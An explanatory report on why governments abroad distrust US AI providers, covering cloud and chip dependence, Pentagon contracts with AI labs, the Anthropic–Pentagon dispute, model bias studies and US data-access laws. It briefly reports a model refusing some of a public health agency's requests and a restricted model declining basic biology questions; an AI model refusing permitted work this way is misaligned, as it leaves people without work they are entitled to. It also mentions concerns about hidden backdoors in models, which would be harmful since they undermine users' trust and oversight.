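# Foreign distrust of US AI providers, and the turn to sovereign and open-weight alternatives

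## How users abroad depend on American AI

American companies build and run most of the strongest AI models that the public can use. A ministry, bank or hospital in another country that relies on one of these models relies on a company that must obey American law. Usually it relies on several such companies, because US firms also lead in cloud computing and AI chip design. Some governments now see this dependence as a security problem as well as a commercial one. They have responded with new public purchasing rules, models trained for their own languages, and a growing interest in models that anyone can download.

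American labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are US firms that train leading models. Their best products are frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability available at the time. Foreign customers worry about jurisdiction, a state's power to give a company legally binding orders. That power can extend to servers the company runs abroad.

### One request, four layers

Suppose an official in a European ministry asks an AI assistant for a two-page summary of a forty-page submission from an industry association. The request passes through an application, a model, a cloud and a set of chips, and each may have a different supplier.

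The application is the part the official sees, perhaps a chat window or a button in a word processor. It sends the document, the official's question and some standing instructions to a model, usually through a programming interface (API), which lets one program call another over the internet. A European firm may well have written the application. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanies a proposed EU law on cloud and AI, notes that European suppliers hold strong positions in some kinds of business software, but that non-EU providers dominate office and productivity programs. If the assistant is part of Microsoft's office suite, its supplier is under US jurisdiction, whereas a German supplier is under German and EU jurisdiction. But a German application that calls an American model passes the document to a second company under a different government, and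 the official may see only the German company's logo.

Europe has a well-known developer of its own, the Paris company Mistral, but a ministry that wants the most capable model available will probably end up with an American lab, which is subject to orders from the US government. The government used that power on 12 June 2026, when the Department of Commerce made Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' use of its model Claude Fable 5 (Computer Weekly, *Data dive*, 2026).

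AI models run on cloud infrastructure. Open Future's *Cloud infrastructure as a foundation for digital sovereignty* (2026) describes cloud computing as renting remote computing power on demand over the internet, which many organisations now do instead of owning the servers they use. The biggest providers are the hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. If a hyperscaler's data centre is in Frankfurt or Dublin, Germany or Ireland can enforce local and EU law at the site, while the United States can give orders to the parent company.

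The European Commission treats the shortage of computing capacity on EU soil as a separate problem from dependence on services from companies headquartered elsewhere. A new American data centre in Dublin eases the shortage but does not reduce the dependence. A foreign takeover of a domestic provider can also create dependence, even if the machines do not move. The Dutch company Solvinity runs cloud services behind the digital identity system that 16.5 million people in the Netherlands use to reach the tax office and other departments. The Commission cites a plan by Kyndryl, an American IT company, to buy Solvinity as an example of how a foreign policy decision could disrupt a domestic public service.

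The bottom layer is the chips that do the arithmetic. Nvidia, an American company, designs the processors that most AI runs on, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Europe makes few chips of any kind. *EU Tech Sovereignty Package Policy Brief* (Blancato, 2026) puts the EU's share of semiconductor manufacturing at 8 to 10%, roughly where it has been since the 1990s. The US government can restrict what Nvidia sells and to whom, and Taiwan has jurisdiction over TSMC's factories there. An order at this level works more slowly than an order to the lab or the cloud company, which can take effect the same day. Chips already installed in a European data centre keep running when exports stop, so the ministry would still get its summary and would feel the loss when it next needed to expand or replace equipment.

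One firm often provides several of these layers, so a ministry abroad may depend on fewer suppliers than it thinks. Google makes office software, trains the Gemini models, runs a cloud and designs some of its own chips. The labs are also moving into infrastructure. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX were among the world's ten largest cloud infrastructure companies for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, when the market was worth $168 billion.

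### Weights, inference and forms of release

How much control a supplier keeps over a language model depends on what it releases. A model consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers, sometimes more than a trillion, that a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. The weights can stay fixed after training. They are stored as a very large file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model.

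Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. Software splits the ministry's document into short pieces of text, known as tokens, and turns each into a list of numbers. The chips combine these lists with the weights through many multiplications and additions to produce a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete. Developers train a model once, or a few times if they update it, but inference happens at every request and needs the weights and the user's text on the same machines. The way the developer releases the model largely determines whose machines those are.

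With hosted access, the model runs on the provider's servers and customers reach it through an app or an API. The provider receives every request and can log, filter or refuse it. It can also replace the model with another. Because only the provider has the weights, customers can't keep running the model if their access ends.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights. *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes such models as available for anyone to download, run and build on. The ministry could install one on its own servers or on those of a local cloud company, and its document would then never reach the developer. It would still need chips, electricity and staff to operate the model. The term "open-weight" describes what the developer has published, which may differ from what a given customer uses. An official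 who opens the Chinese company DeepSeek's own app is using hosted access, so the document goes to DeepSeek even though the company also publishes weights.

A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code and an account of its data detailed enough for outsiders to inspect and reproduce the work, but the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) uses the term for any model with a recognised open-source licence, such as Apache or MIT. Such a licence sets out what users may do with the model, but it need not require the developer to disclose the training texts. A government would want to know about those texts if it suspected that someone had built a slant into the model's answers.

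### How large the dependence is

Non-EU companies provide more than 80% of the EU's digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to a European Commission figure reported in Daily Sabah's *EU unveils tech sovereignty package to advance own AI, cloud capacity*. Blancato adds that the imports come mainly from the United States. The figure combines software subscriptions with patents and includes Asian suppliers, so it doesn't measure how much of Europe's AI is American.

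Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70% of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% by 2022 and has stayed near that level. Their revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. The two largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, hold 2% each.

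Other counts differ somewhat:

| Source | Three US hyperscalers | European providers |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy Research Group | 70% | about 15% |
| European Commission, impact assessment | around 70% | 15% |

The EU's security think tank, EUISS (2025), reports that the three American firms held nearly two-thirds of the market in 2024 and European firms 15%, down from 22% in 2017. DIGITAL SME, a lobby for small technology firms, puts the European share below 13%, a difference too small to change the overall picture. The 15% figure is better supported because Synergy tracks the providers' revenues and both EU bodies arrive at the same number. DIGITAL SME is campaigning for a European preference in public contracts, so it has a reason to favour a low figure.

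The age of the market-share data matters more. In late November 2026, Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) still gave European providers 15% and the three American providers over 70%. It took the European figure from a June Commission text, but the Synergy release with the same numbers dates from July 2025. Worldwide shares have shifted since then. Haranas reports that Google gained three percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Amazon lost three. A European customer who followed that trend would have switched from one American supplier to another.

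In a mid-2024 Synergy ranking reproduced by the European Commission, the six largest cloud companies in Europe are all American: the three hyperscalers, followed by Oracle, Salesforce and IBM. The six largest in China are all Chinese, partly because China does not let foreign-invested companies provide data centre services directly and requires them to work through local partners.

Europe relies on American cloud providers in large part because they started early. Amazon set up AWS in 2002, and the American providers soon had large government customers, including the Central Intelligence Agency, which signed a $600 million contract with AWS in 2013. When European demand took off, they already had the data centres, range of services and partners to meet it. They have kept spending. According to European Commission figures, Google invested $9.6 billion in data centres worldwide in the third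 quarter of 2025 alone, more than twenty times the €361 million that OVHcloud, a French company and one of Europe's best-known providers, invested in its whole financial year.

Customers then find it hard to leave. Providers charge fees for moving data out, store it in proprietary formats and sign clients to long contracts, and a client's staff get used to one company's tools. AWS and Azure each offer more than 200 services, against about 80 at OVHcloud or Scaleway, another French provider. A customer who wants the same range from European providers has to combine several of them, though the Commission does not think their services are worse. The large cloud companies sell their new AI applications together with the cloud products that clients already have, so a ministry that chose Azure for its email ten years ago will find it much easier to buy AI from Microsoft than from another supplier.

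Britain, outside the EU, is similarly dependent. Computer Weekly, working with the data firm Tussell, examined the spending of more than 1,100 central and local government organisations and found that 95% bought hyperscale cloud services in the financial year 2023/24. The figure rises to 99% when it includes purchases of software that runs on a hyperscaler's cloud.

These percentages cover rented computing and software in general, so they are little guide to who makes the models. For models, market share matters less than what a customer gives up by avoiding American providers. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Z AI. They are some months behind, and Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.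 A European ministry that wants to avoid an American lab can therefore get a good model, but it will often be less capable than the latest American ones, and its developer may well be in China.

### Three fears

Foreign distrust of American AI includes several worries, which people often conflate when they argue about it. The first is that a lab will put US security interests ahead of its foreign customers' needs, in how its models behave or in how it uses what it knows about those customers. This worry is about the lab's loyalties, and it could be justified even if no court or agency ever ordered the lab to act.

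The second fear is that US authorities can read the data. The ministry's forty pages must be sent to the machines that run the model, and if an American company controls those machines, American law may oblige it to hand over the text. The third is that users will lose the service because a government orders it cut off or the provider withdraws it. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the bill that the impact assessment accompanies, names both foreign laws that mandate access to data and the risk that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors could disrupt service provision".

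The fears call for different remedies. A second supplier in another country helps if the first cuts off service, but it does not stop the first from disclosing data it already holds. Encrypting stored files protects them from some kinds of access but does not help if the service stops. Running a downloaded model on the ministry's own servers solves much of both problems, but the model keeps any bias its developer trained into the weights.

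## Do American AI companies serve US security interests?

Critics who accuse American labs of serving US security interests may mean that the labs willingly sell to the military and intelligence agencies, that they obey their government's lawful orders, or that their models' answers favour American positions. These charges are separate, since a lab with a large Pentagon contract may sell a model that describes a border dispute even-handedly, and a lab with no military customers still has to obey court orders.

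The argument for distrust can be set out in three steps:

1. American labs work with US security agencies.
2. That work can conflict with the interests of users abroad.
3. When it does, the labs cannot refuse the agencies, or will not.

A ministry that accepts all three steps should expect an American lab to side with Washington in a conflict. The last step is the hardest to judge, and most of the evidence on it comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

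### Defence and intelligence contracts

More is public about Anthropic's security work than about its rivals', because the company sued the government in March 2026 and the details entered the court record. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) dates the work to 2024, when US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret projects. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. A month later the company agreed to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government.

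Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than its ordinary customers got, allowing the department to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence, for offensive cyber operations and for some intelligence collection.

The same Pentagon office made agreements with OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI in the summer of 2025, each with the same $200 million ceiling. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, a platform for Pentagon staff that opened that December. OpenAI made another deal in late February 2026, hours after the government punished Anthropic (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). So the first step of the argument holds for all four companies.

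### Government testing before release

US officials also examine new models before the public can use them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for risks to national security. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

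Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, or none, so that evaluators can find out what the models could do in the wrong hands. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to prevent misuse and harm. Staff from other parts of government may take part, and some of the testing can be classified. This is sensible as a safety measure, but an official who learns how well an unrestricted model breaks into computers also learns how useful it might be for espionage. A foreign government has no way to check that the results are used only for safety.

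These tests are voluntary, but OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 shows that this can mean little in practice. On 26 June 2026 the company released the model to only about 20 companies, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each of them. Quartz (2026) traced the request for this arrangement to the White House offices for cyber security and for science and technology policy. OpenAI said publicly that it had shared the names of its partners with the government, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a staff memo obtained by The Information that officials would be "approving access customer by customer".

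CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, and the general release followed on 9 July. A White House official objected when reporters described this as a green light. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), pointing to an executive order of 2 June that rules out compulsory licensing of AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the order also calls for agencies to set up a scheme in which companies can offer the government up to 30 days of early access.

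The official was right that OpenAI had no legal duty to wait. But two weeks before the preview, the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, and any lab would have known that it might face similar treatment if it refused. Foreign customers waited less than two weeks. The more serious problem is that officials in Washington had a say in who got access first. OpenAI complained that the process kept its tools from "global partners" and said it should not become the default.

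### Where the agencies' work and foreign users' interests collide

Much security work, such as a Pentagon clerk using Claude to tidy up a maintenance schedule, harms no one abroad. Offensive cyber operations can, because they rely on flaws in software that people use everywhere. An intelligence agency may want a flaw to stay open so that it can get into a rival's network, while a hospital in Lyon running the same software needs it patched.

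Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is very good at finding such flaws, illustrates this conflict. In April 2026, the company announced that it would use the model for defensive work and offered early access to selected technology firms and US government partners. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, the main US electronic spying agency, was among the first government users. The agency also has defensive duties, and nothing in the record shows that it used Mythos to attack anyone. But a foreign customer can't tell which flaws the agency found or what it did with them.

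Another case involved open conflict with a foreign state. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises media reports, which Anthropic itself submitted to the court, that the company had raised concerns with the defence contractor Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

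The labs can reply that a security contract does not by itself expose foreign customers' data or change the product they receive. The record on Claude Gov largely supports this. Claude Gov is a separate product, and the ordinary Claude did not accommodate government users. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial model in 2025, Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. The contract terms that the court described do not give the Pentagon access to other customers' requests. However, the contracts do not determine whether American law gives the authorities another way to obtain them.

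The labs' reply is weaker than it looks when applied to the product itself. When Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back on sale on 1 July 2026, after the June export order, it had added restrictions as part of its agreement with the government. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes how the model now blocked some cyber security questions and passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Some users also found it worse at routine coding and more reluctant to answer basic biology questions. These changes came from an order and the negotiations after it, so they don't contradict the labs' claim about contracts, but they show that a US security decision changed the product for customers around the world.

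### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract that made the model available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine could kill without a human making the decision. Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

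The talks, mostly by email, stayed polite for months. But in January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the words "any lawful use", and the disagreement reached the press. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and everyone who worked with the Pentagon. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats seem inconsistent, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as indispensable.

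Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred any firm doing business with the military from doing business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies began dropping Claude within days. The Pentagon formalized the label on 3 March, but the next morning its chief negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, was still sending Amodei draft contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here."

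Anthropic went to two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One, from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had acted to punish the company for criticising them, violating its right to free speech, and that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier but could not organise a boycott.

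The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviews decisions made under it. On 25 September that court sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority read the act as covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's view that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On free speech, the majority saw the facts differently from Lin, saying that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its public advocacy.

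The government-wide ban and the contractor boycott are gone, but the Pentagon may still keep Claude out of its own supply chain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned panels that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

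### Independence, or the price of refusing

These events could reassure a foreign customer. Anthropic, an American lab, publicly refused to sell to the US military on the terms it demanded, sued, won one of its two cases, and stayed in business. Even while officials were calling the company a threat, other parts of the government wanted Mythos, and in April Amodei had talks at the White House that the company described as productive.

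The same events are less reassuring for other AI labs. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. The company estimated that the full measures would eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. These are a plaintiff's estimates, and Lin's injunction prevented most of the loss, but a rival deciding whether to refuse the government would still have to take them seriously.

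American technology companies used to face milder consequences for refusing military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Four years later the Pentagon gave Google a share of a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Google had also promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

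Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, raises a similar concern about uncertainty for contractors. CCIA's members sell to the government, so they have an interest in a narrow reading of the law, but the worry follows from the majority's reasoning. If officials had punished Anthropic only for its public criticism, as Lin found, a lab could protect itself by refusing quietly, but that would not work if refusing the term was enough to bring the label.

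Anthropic's surveillance limit protected Americans but not foreign citizens, and the terms the company was defending already allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence. The limit on autonomous weapons would protect people abroad, who are the most likely targets of American weapons. But Amodei defended it mainly by arguing that the technology was not ready, and a better model could remove that objection.

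The February dispute was about a sale, whereas in June the government gave Anthropic an order. The company disagreed with the order but disabled the two models for everyone on the day it arrived. The third step of the argument therefore holds for lawful orders, which a lab can contest in court but can't simply ignore. It goes too far for contracts, because a lab can turn one down, as Anthropic did. But foreign customers would be unwise to count on several labs refusing contracts if they face the consequences Anthropic did, or on any lab refusing for foreign customers' sake.

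### Whether models take their country's side

Even without a contract or order, a model could favour American positions because of the texts it learned from or the people who trained it. Researchers have tested this by asking models from different countries the same political questions.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, international cooperation and alliances. Five of the models were American (two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The other two were Mixtral 8x22B, from France's Mistral, and Qwen2 72B, from China's Alibaba. The answers did not divide by nationality, as Qwen, Gemini and the smaller Llama all gave significantly more escalatory advice than Claude and GPT-4o. All seven models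 treated some countries differently from others, and they often recommended milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain, which is hard to describe as loyalty to Washington. The models may have learned to expect America and its allies to use force, because that expectation is common in writing about world affairs.

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl et al., 2024) found a clearer link with a model's origin. The researchers asked almost twenty models, including American, Chinese and European ones, to describe about 4,000 politically important people, and measured how favourable each description was. Descriptions of the same person varied with the region the model came from and with which of the six official United Nations languages the question was in. The American models also differed from one another, especially on people associated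 with progressive values.

The two results can be reconciled, since a model's origin seems to influence how favorably it describes people more than what it would advise a government to do in a crisis. The title of the Buyl study is slightly stronger than its method supports, because differences between models could come from the developers' choices or just from the mix of texts in each language. Both studies also tested models that the labs have since replaced. They give a foreign ministry good reason to expect a regional point of view in an American model, but much less reason to suspect that someone tuned it to serve US security policy.

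A ministry would struggle to check a US model for hidden behavior, and US officials have acknowledged the difficulty. Michael justified the label on Anthropic partly by warning that its model "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". According to Huamani, government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect the way it inspects hardware. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than comparable models, so buyers of those models face the same uncertainty.

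The Pentagon was better protected than most foreign customers. It received fixed copies of Claude that Anthropic could not alter or switch off, and it tested each new version before use. The appeals court thought this was not enough, because the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber" and would keep needing new versions trained by Anthropic. Foreign governments need new versions too, and if they use hosted access, the provider decides when to withdraw the old ones.

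## Can US authorities read foreign users' data?

Two laws let US authorities demand what an AI company's customers type, even if the government has no contract with the company. Police and prosecutors use the CLOUD Act of 2018, and intelligence agencies use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

### Warrants under the CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute over emails stored in Dublin. In 2013 US investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's account. Microsoft refused to hand over the messages it kept in Ireland, arguing that an American warrant had no force there, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2016. Before the Supreme Court could rule, Congress passed the CLOUD Act. It added a section to the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which governs how the government gets emails and files from the companies that hold them. A provider must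 now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is stored in the US or abroad.

Older rules still determine which order investigators need. To read messages or files, they normally need a warrant from a judge, which requires probable cause to believe that the account holds evidence of a crime. A subpoena or a court order with a lower standard of proof is often enough to get a customer's name, payment details or connection times.

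The provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order. If the customer is not American and does not live in the United States, the CLOUD Act gives the provider 14 days to object that disclosure could break a foreign country's law, but only if that country has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have one. The EU and the United States opened talks in 2019, but until an agreement is in force, a provider that holds a French hospital's files can't raise this objection. It can still ask the judge to weigh the American need for the evidence against the foreign law, under an older doctrine called comity, but the judge may order disclosure anyway. The hospital may never get the chance to object, because a court can forbid the provider to tell it about the order.

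French senators asked Microsoft about US access to French data on 10 June 2025, during an inquiry into public purchasing. According to PPC Land, they asked whether Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. He could not. The exchange concerned data from UGAP, which buys for schools, town halls and other public bodies, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. ActuIA quotes the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data". Carniaux added that this had never happened.

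The testimony is good evidence of what the law requires, but it is not evidence that Microsoft has handed over French public data. Any American provider would have had to give the same answer.

### Collection under Section 702

Section 702 has a different purpose and a much lower threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification with rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret, reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. The government can then direct American communications and cloud companies to help with the collection.

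No judge approves individual targets. Each must be a foreigner whom the agencies reasonably believe to be outside the United States. The agencies must be seeking foreign intelligence, but they need not suspect the person of a crime. They pick out a target's communications by email address or phone number. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the privacy site anoni.net, cites official estimates of 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect messages from people who are merely in contact with a target.

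Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but existing authorisations remain valid until they expire, and the surveillance court had approved a new one in March. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Providers must still obey the directives they received. They can challenge a directive in the surveillance court, but it can hold them in contempt if they lose and still refuse to comply. In June, Defense One (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the agencies could add new targets after the lapse.

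Congress may revive the law before the new members arrive in January. The leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees want it to, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), while Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups are holding out for major reforms, including a warrant requirement. The requirement would apply to searches for Americans' communications, so it would not help foreign users.

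Foreign users would gain more if Congress did nothing and let the March authorisation run out. The agencies would then generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent. This would protect a doctor in Lyon much better, but not a foreign ministry, because FISA counts a foreign government as a foreign power. A permanent lapse looks unlikely, however, because Section 702 contributes to over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing, by the government's own account (Michigan Public, 2026).

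### Prompts, files, logs and memory

Congress wrote neither the Stored Communications Act nor Section 702 with AI models in mind. The Stored Communications Act applies to companies that carry messages or offer the public computer storage or processing, which fairly describes companies that host AI assistants. In a 2025 child-abuse case, US investigators treated OpenAI as such a company and obtained a warrant ordering it to hand over a ChatGPT user's data. Section 702 covers the same kinds of company, and in 2024 Congress extended it to other firms with access to equipment that carries or stores communications.

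The public evidence on how Section 702 applies to AI is indirect. Apple lists photos, email and device backups among the things a FISA order can require. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* infers from this that agencies could demand any such files if the provider holds the encryption keys. Extending this to saved conversations with a model requires a further inference, but a small one, because the provider usually stores them in a form it can read.

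| Data | CLOUD Act | Section 702, for a target's account |
|---|---|---|
| Account, payment and connection records | Yes (settled) | Yes (settled for email and cloud services) |
| Saved prompts, answers and uploaded files | Yes, with a warrant (well supported) | Probably (inferred from email and backups) |
| Stored memory: notes an assistant keeps about a user between chats | Probably, with a warrant (inferred from other stored files) | Probably (same inference) |
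| Usage and safety logs | Yes, if the company still has them; with a warrant if they contain the user's words | Probably (inferred) |
| Text the company deletes once the model has answered | Nothing left to produce; live capture needs a wiretap order | Possible through continuing collection (inferred) |

The two laws also differ on data stored abroad. The CLOUD Act explicitly covers it, while Section 702 has no matching provision, and the Congressional Research Service describes Section 702 as a domestic surveillance power. It is therefore less certain that a Section 702 directive would reach an American lab's servers in Frankfurt than that a warrant would, although a cautious customer would assume that it does.

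### The conflict with EU law

European critics often argue that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to obey such demands. They cite Article 48, which says that a foreign court's or agency's order to hand over personal data has force in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal-assistance treaty. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, partly supports this argument in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025). Under the guidelines, an American prosecutor's direct request to a company in France does not itself give the company a legal basis for sending the data. If a legal-assistance treaty exists, the company should generally refer the prosecutor to the French authorities.

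But a prosecutor can instead order the US parent company to produce the files, and the parent can ask its French subsidiary for them. The Board considers that this falls outside Article 48, because the order goes to a company in the prosecutor's own country. The subsidiary still needs a lawful reason to process the data and an approved basis for sending them abroad. Article 48 is therefore weakest in the case that worries European customers most. A provider may still have to break one country's law to obey the other's, depending on the data and whether one of the GDPR's other grounds for transfer applies.

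One such ground is the EU–US Data Privacy Framework of 2023, under which the European Commission accepts that participating American companies protect personal data adequately. By November 2026 it had more than 3,700 participants. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had struck down two earlier arrangements, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because US surveillance practices did not meet EU standards. To answer the court's objections, President Biden issued an executive order limiting what the agencies may collect and set up a Data Protection Review Court within the US Justice Department to hear Europeans' complaints.

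Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework and lost on 3 September 2025. The judges found the review court independent enough. They also accepted that agencies may collect data in bulk without prior approval if a court can review the decision afterwards. Latombe has appealed to the Court of Justice. His grounds, listed in *Case C-703/25 P* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), include the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges and the US president's power to secretly change the permitted aims of bulk collection.

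The appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026. In June, the US Supreme Court had ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that enforces companies' promises under the framework. The Austrian privacy group noyb, whose founder Max Schrems brought down the two earlier arrangements, argued in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling removed the independent oversight EU law requires. The European Data Protection Board asked the European Commission to review the framework.

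The Commission replies that the ruling chiefly affects the commercial side of the framework and has little to do with government access. Louisa Klingvall, the official in charge, said this at a conference covered in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). She is right about the Trade Commission, but her reply does not address another objection from noyb, that the review court's independence rests on an executive order that a president can rewrite. The General Court did not really test that objection against current conditions either, since its judgment appears to rely on US law as it stood in July 2023, according to the National Law Review. The framework remains valid until the Commission withdraws it or the Court of Justice annuls it.

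If Latombe won, European organisations would find it harder to send personal data to American companies lawfully, and many would fall back on standard contractual clauses. The ruling would not change the powers that US investigators and agencies have over those companies.

### A hospital's options

Suppose a hospital in Lyon uses an American lab's hosted model to turn doctors' notes into discharge letters. Encryption protects each note as it crosses the internet, but the provider's server has to decrypt it before the model can use it. Good encryption makes text look random, so a model given the encrypted note would produce nonsense. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, but it is far too slow for everyday use with large models. The patient's details are therefore readable for at least a few seconds on a machine the provider controls.

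The hospital might first ask for storage in Europe, which helps it comply with the GDPR and keeps the notes close to European regulators. But this offers little protection from the CLOUD Act, whose reach depends on who controls the data. The notes could be better protected if a European company ran the servers and the American company had no access, as providers of some sovereign clouds built on US technology promise.

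With **customer-held encryption keys**, the hospital keeps the key to its stored notes and conversation history, so a provider that receives a warrant for those files can hand over only scrambled data. This can work well for a messaging service such as Signal, which could provide only the dates of an account's creation and last connection when a US grand jury demanded a user's records in 2026. But Signal only passes messages along, while a model has to process the text itself, so the hospital's system must unlock each note for the provider whenever it requests a letter. Many cloud products also keep the "customer's" key in the provider's own key service, which weakens the protection further.

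**Confidential computing** is meant to protect the text during those few seconds. The processor sets aside an area of memory that even the server's operator can't read, and produces a signed statement of which software is running inside. The hospital's system checks the statement and sends the note only if the software is the version it expects. Inside, the processor decrypts the note, the model writes the letter, and the processor encrypts the letter before it is sent back. If all this works, the provider has no readable text to give anyone.

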